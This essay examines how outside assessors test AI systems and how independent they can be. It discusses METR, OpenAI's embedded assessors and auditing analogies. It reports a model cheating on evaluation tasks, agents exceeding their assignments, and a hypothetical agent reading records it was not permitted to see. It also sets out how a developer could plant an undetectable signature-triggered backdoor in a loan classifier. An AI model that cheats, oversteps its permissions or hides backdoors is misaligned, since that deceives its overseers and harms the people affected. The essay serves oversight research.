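METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why that interval reaches 11,400 hours. METR usually counts cheating as failure. This makes sense if the aim is to learn what the model can do within the rules, though the model might have completed some of those tasks without cheating if it had tried.

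The bank would face the same choice. Suppose its agent handles 100 applications and gets 70 right by permitted means and 10 wrong. In the other 20, it reaches the right decision after opening records it had no permission to read. Its success rate is 70% if those 20 count as failures, 90% if they count as successes and 87.5% if the assessor discards them. The bank should care most about those 20 cases, but a single success rate doesn't show them, so the assessor should publish all three counts.

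METR finds it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI caught and reported fairly obvious misbehaviour such as Sol's cheating, since this suggests that the company would also notice something worse. METR may worry more if future models show much less misbehaviour, because they may have learned to avoid detection. It thinks a conventional test before release can't settle whether they have, because the assessor would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

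A test can also reject correct answers. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers had long used to compare models. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A flawless programmer could therefore lose marks on about 16% of the whole set.

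The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. The two defects shift scores in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. An assessor of the loan agent should therefore check a sample of its apparent successes by hand, as well as its failures. If an experienced loan officer disagrees with the answer key, the key may be wrong.

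### A backdoor that tests cannot find

Better tests would fix much of this, but what testing can find has a mathematical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest developer can hide a backdoor that no practical amount of testing will reveal. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier.

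The construction relies on digital signatures, which people already use to prove that a message is authentic. Whoever holds a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The dishonest developer builds such a check into the classifier:

1. The classifier reads certain inconspicuous details of an application, such as the faintest variations in a scanned payslip, as a possible signature on the rest.
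2. If the signature is valid, the classifier reverses its normal decision.
3. If it isn't, the classifier behaves exactly like an honest one.

The developer can now sell approvals by making tiny changes to customers' payslips. An assessor who can only submit applications will not see a difference unless she produces a valid signature by chance. If each application has a single valid signature of 128 bits, she would need about 5 × 10²¹ years on average to find it at a billion guesses a second.

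The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but most of the world's online banking depends on them. The proof also assumes that the assessor has realistic computing power and can't look inside the model. An assessor who could look inside might notice the part that checks signatures, though she couldn't use it.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a second theorem for an assessor who has both the complete model and its training data. It covers random Fourier features, a simpler training method in which the developer draws many random numbers and then trains on top of them. A dishonest developer follows the method correctly but draws the numbers from a distribution with a pattern hidden along a secret direction. An assessor who doesn't know the direction has no efficient way to distinguish these numbers from those an honest developer would draw. The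 theorem assumes that continuous learning with errors, a problem related to modern cryptography, is hard to solve.

The two theorems show that an assessor who searches a model thoroughly and finds no backdoor can't in general conclude that it has none, sometimes even with full access to its internals. They don't show that any real model contains a backdoor, and both assume that a developer, or an intruder in the developer's systems, deliberately plants one. The stronger theorem also doesn't cover the way companies train language models.

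A bank can still protect itself against a backdoor that it can't detect. It could lower the quality of every uploaded scan, which would probably destroy a signature hidden in the faint details. The cap on limit changes would also restrict how much an attacker could gain by triggering the backdoor.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

A correct finding applies only to the system the assessor examined, and small changes to that system add up quickly. If a bank updates its AI agent's software every week, and each update has a 2% chance of affecting a finding, the chance that no update affects it in a year is 0.98⁵², or about 35%.

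Brundage and colleagues want assessors to check things more often if they change faster. An assessor might examine the bank's procedures once a year, repeat the relevant tests after each major update, and use a program to monitor the agent's behaviour every day.

Sometimes the tested version of a model differs from the released version from the start. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi points out that METR had tested an early version of the underlying model, which was better at AI research than the version Anthropic released. This is fairly harmless for a test of dangerous abilities, since the released model can probably do less. But a finding about how often the early version cheats wouldn't automatically apply to the released one.

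An assessor can check with little effort whether a company has replaced the model she assessed. During the assessment, she records how often the model gives each answer to a set of unusual questions, which gives her a statistical signature to compare with the live system's answers later. If a new version clearly differs on 3% of such questions, a test with 100 of them will detect the change about 95% of the time. But a dishonest company that recognised her questions could send them to the old model and everything else to the new one. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced emissions while they lasted.

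A digital fingerprint of the weights is more exact, because altering even one number produces a different fingerprint. But it only identifies a file, and the company could show the assessor one file while running another. Hardware attestation is meant to prevent this. The chip, or a secure part of the machine, fingerprints the software and weights as they load, then signs a report with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The assessor sends a new random number for the chip to include, so the company can't reuse an old report. She then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.

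The fingerprint establishes what one machine loaded, provided the chip is sound and the manufacturer is honest. The assessor also needs the machine to sign each answer to know that customers' answers come from it. The fingerprint has to include the instructions, filters and tools, or the bank could change them without changing the fingerprint.

Cryptography can show which model produced an answer without requiring trust in a chip. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which locks them in without revealing them, and attaches to each answer a mathematical proof that the committed model produced it. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights. Generating the proof takes far more computation than generating the answer, so the method is currently impractical for the large models that banks rent.

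The hardware route is closer to everyday use, but it isn't ready. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AISI that used the secure areas of Nvidia chips to keep the company's model private from the assessor and the assessor's tests private from the company. As of January 2026, the trial had covered only small systems that weren't in production. Until such checks work at full scale, the bank's laboratory will mostly have to trust the technology company that the model scoring applications in June is the one the laboratory tested in March.

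## Can an assessor be independent of the company it assesses?

An assessor with good methods may still hesitate to publish a bad result about the company that gave her the work. How much the company can influence her depends on who employs, selects and pays her, who grants her access, which employees she may talk to and who decides what she publishes. People often call her independent just because she works for a different organisation.

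The invented bank could influence its laboratory in any of these ways. It might hint at a contract for next year, withhold the night shift's logs, or send a press officer to every interview.

Selection can distort the result even if every laboratory is honest. Suppose five laboratories each have a 30% chance of missing a fault in the loan agent's stop button. The bank asks all five for a preliminary opinion and hires one that found nothing. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them misses the fault is:

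1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

A laboratory picked at random would miss the fault 30% of the time, but the bank can find one that misses it 83% of the time.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In an embedded assessment, outside researchers work inside a company for weeks or months and use some of its internal records. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will do this.

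| Assessor | Task | What it may examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Models at several stages of training, code, training data, monitoring systems | Six people for four months; only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts, monitoring records | One training run; a broader check of the monitoring still needs agreement |
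| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs by studying the models' internals | Internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI chose the organisations and must also approve the people Transluce sends. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest issues. Any company would want to screen outsiders before showing them confidential information, but it could also use this power to keep out a harsh critic.

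Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. METR doesn't take payment for its assessments either, although its *Featured Research* acknowledges that AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That money comes from elsewhere, so METR can displease OpenAI without putting its funding at risk. But only OpenAI can give METR access to OpenAI's unreleased models, so even an unpaid assessor has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

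Goodfire is less clearly an outside judge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work, though Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's help may well make the models safer, but if it helps repair a model, it shouldn't be the only judge of whether the repair worked.

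### Access to records and people

Apollo's access is fairly deep, though limited. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will see results of reinforcement learning runs, including the available reasoning and the rewards the model received. This could show whether training encouraged a model to undermine its safeguards. OpenAI may withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible or because of security or intellectual property concerns, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

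That promise is valuable but hard to enforce, since Apollo can't easily tell why OpenAI has refused to show it something. Transluce has a partial remedy. It can ask for more access during the six weeks, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

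OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. If an employee OpenAI hasn't selected approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee who wants to report a problem that her manager has ignored probably won't come forward under those conditions.

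Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report that it declined. Suppose the bank's night officer tells the laboratory that nobody gave her the password for the stop button. Under this rule, the laboratory would have to ask the bank to confirm her account or watch a night shift itself before publishing it. The rule protects the bank from rumours, and her claim is easy to check. It would be much harder to confirm that a manager had told staff to ignore an alarm.

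### Who decides what the public reads?

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo has agreed to similar terms. Both assessors are allowed to explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions, so even if OpenAI removes evidence for a finding, readers can learn that something important is missing.

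These terms are better than some earlier ones. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed AI companies, OpenAI answered that it reported outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to decide what to report. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post.

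That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks to attack its monitoring system. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and their company-issued devices never left the premises. According to Channel NewsAsia, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the assessors weren't free to disclose what it had redacted.

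An assessor can state briefly whether redactions removed anything important to its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where the report notes it, none of the companies redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. If the bank's laboratory couldn't sign such a statement, a customer would know to be careful.

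The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Transluce will examine at least one such model but can't tell the public what it finds. The board's committee will get the complete findings, so somebody other than the managers responsible for the model will read them, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

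OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. This is one of seven principles for outside assessors that it set out in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could exploit immediately, but less so for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because publishing that wouldn't help an attacker.

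### The pledge of employee-like access

In September, Anthropic promised to give independent embedded evaluators the access of an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then made a similar promise of "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees help assessors find their blind spots, she said. thezvi says that none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the primary job of an embedded evaluator. But he welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners.

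OpenAI had recently dismissed three employees who worked on safety. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing in an outside safety collaboration. He doesn't judge whether the dismissals were justified. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He now calls Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to walk back quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, recalls asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" after hearing assessors negotiate for small improvements in access.

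The three have a personal dispute with OpenAI, so readers should treat their account of its motives with some care. Their account of the access is better supported, because Transluce's and Apollo's announcements confirm the limits. The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to assessors, whether or not OpenAI intended this.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. That is mostly true, although Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain the gap between the pledge and the agreements, because OpenAI already knows what access its employees have.

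There are better reasons for limits. Internal messages contain personal matters and legal advice, and AI companies worry that evaluators could take their secrets to rivals. California has also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, so an assessor's notes might end up in court. These concerns would justify filtering the messages or restricting what assessors can copy, but not a narrow choice of questions.

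In October, METR published a broader proposal for a survey of misalignment that would try to establish the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's agents. According to Mother Jones, METR's researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR is "less expansive", but METR sets its own priorities within the one training run the agreement covers.

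Anthropic has also worked with METR since its pledge. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, publishing its review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings on 20 October and its review of the section on automated research on 5 November. Such a review can find errors in the company's argument, but it is not the same as working inside the company with an employee's access. In March, before the pledge, a METR researcher did spend three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

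### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much outsiders can do with limited time. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood took part, and METR took no payment. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

They searched about 1,300 agent transcripts. If all three had worked eight hours a day for the six days on nothing else, they would have had less than seven minutes per transcript, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They considered the agents' judgment and reliability "significantly worse" than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

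Mother Jones concludes that this was "not exactly a complete study". Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the criticism seems fair. Still, the investigators published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, including messages in which agents recognised that they were exceeding their assignment. The short visit probably limited the result more than any reluctance to criticise the company did. A finding backed by quoted messages is much more reliable than a count produced by an AI classifier.

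If the bank's laboratory used AI to search a million log entries, it could have people check a random sample of the results, including entries the AI had marked as harmless. It should also use a different model from the one in the loan agent, because the same model might miss the same problem. These checks take time, so the contract should let the assessor extend her visit if she finds something unexpected.

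### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how selection and payment affect auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial of a different arrangement, conducted with the state regulator.

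The trial covered 473 plants. The 240 plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers made several changes together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Technical staff revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, which the researchers called back-checks.
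- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate they had been.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Some auditing firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the incentives mattered and the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

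The changes might work better together, as the example of the invented bank shows. Suppose a laboratory earns 50,000 euros a year from the bank and hopes to keep the contract for ten years. If it has a 40% chance of losing the contract after a bad report, reporting honestly costs it 200,000 euros on average. If inspectors repeat one assessment in five and always catch a false report, the penalty has to exceed a million euros to outweigh that loss. If a regulator assigns the laboratory instead, an honest report costs it nothing, and a much smaller penalty is enough.

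The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them as a package. It also had advantages that AI assessment lacks. An inspector could return to the same chimney with the same instrument, but nobody has an instrument that can settle a disagreement between two teams about whether a model is concealing its intentions. There were also hundreds of plants and many auditors, whereas only a few companies build leading AI models and few organisations can assess them.

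The comparison with Gujarat fits the loan agent better because there are many banks, many laboratories can time a stop command, and an inspector can repeat the test by pressing the same button. A regulator could copy the Gujarat design for banks long before anyone could do so for OpenAI.

### Credit ratings and licensed verifiers

Keller Scholl objects that private AI verification could repeat the failure of the credit rating agencies. These agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but since the 1970s the companies that sell the debt have mostly paid. A seller could approach several agencies and hire the one that offered the best grade, much like the bank with its five laboratories.

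The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. This doesn't prove that the fees caused the bad ratings. The agencies' models badly underestimated the chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, a mistake they could have made without any conflict of interest. But an agency with a more pessimistic model would have lost business, so the fees gave agencies little reason to look for the mistake.

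Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that has championed California's plan for verification organisations, argues for licensed verifiers. The government would decide the safety outcomes it wants, and private experts would work out how to test for them. A government agency has trouble hiring enough people who understand the newest models, while specialist firms can change their tests quickly. The government could take away a verifier's licence if it did poor work.

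The rating agencies had official recognition too. American regulators used the grades of recognised agencies in their rules for banks, which created demand for ratings whether or not they were accurate. Regulators also couldn't easily exclude any of the three agencies that dominated the market. It could be just as hard to exclude an AI verifier if only a few are capable of the work.

Scholl's comparison is therefore a strong objection to a licence that the government grants once and rarely reviews, but a weaker one to a system in which the licensing body regularly repeats the verifiers' work, as the inspectors did in Gujarat. Freedman's proposal depends on these repeat checks working, and they are likely to be its most expensive part.

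### How could assessors become more independent?

**Pooled funding** would stop a company from rewarding or punishing an assessor through her fee. Developers could pay into a common fund according to their size, and the fund would pay the assessors. METR already uses philanthropic funding instead, but donors have their own priorities and may stop giving. Neither source helps if the company still chooses the assessor or can end her access.

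**Random assignment** would stop companies from choosing their own assessors. Companies would object, with some reason, that a randomly chosen assessor may lack the right skills. A regulator could draw only from assessors qualified for the particular task, though for leading models there might be only two or three. There would also be political resistance. In 2010, the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law ordered a study first, and the regulator never adopted the system.

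**Cooling-off periods** make people wait before moving between an assessor and a company it has assessed. American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if someone from its audit team became the company's chief executive or chief financial officer within the previous year. OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessors includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A waiting period makes a future job less tempting and reduces the risk that an assessor will take secrets to a rival. But many people who understand how to train a leading model have worked at a company that makes one, so a long waiting period would exclude some of the best assessors.

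**A supervisor of assessors** could repeat some of their work and punish those who do it badly. After the accounting scandals around Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Fees on those companies provide most of its funding, so pooled funding is practical. A supervisor for AI would need the same access as the assessor to repeat her tests, and the companies would probably resist giving it. It could begin with the easier job of publishing who chose and paid each assessor and what the company refused to show her.

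**Legal protection** would help an assessor who finds something the company wants to hide. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks AI companies to promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith. A law could go further and cancel any contract term that stops an assessor from reporting a serious danger to a regulator. It should also protect employees who talk to the assessor, since she often depends on them to know where to look. But a company that can't sue an assessor can still decline to invite her back, so legal protection would work best if a regulator also controlled her appointment.
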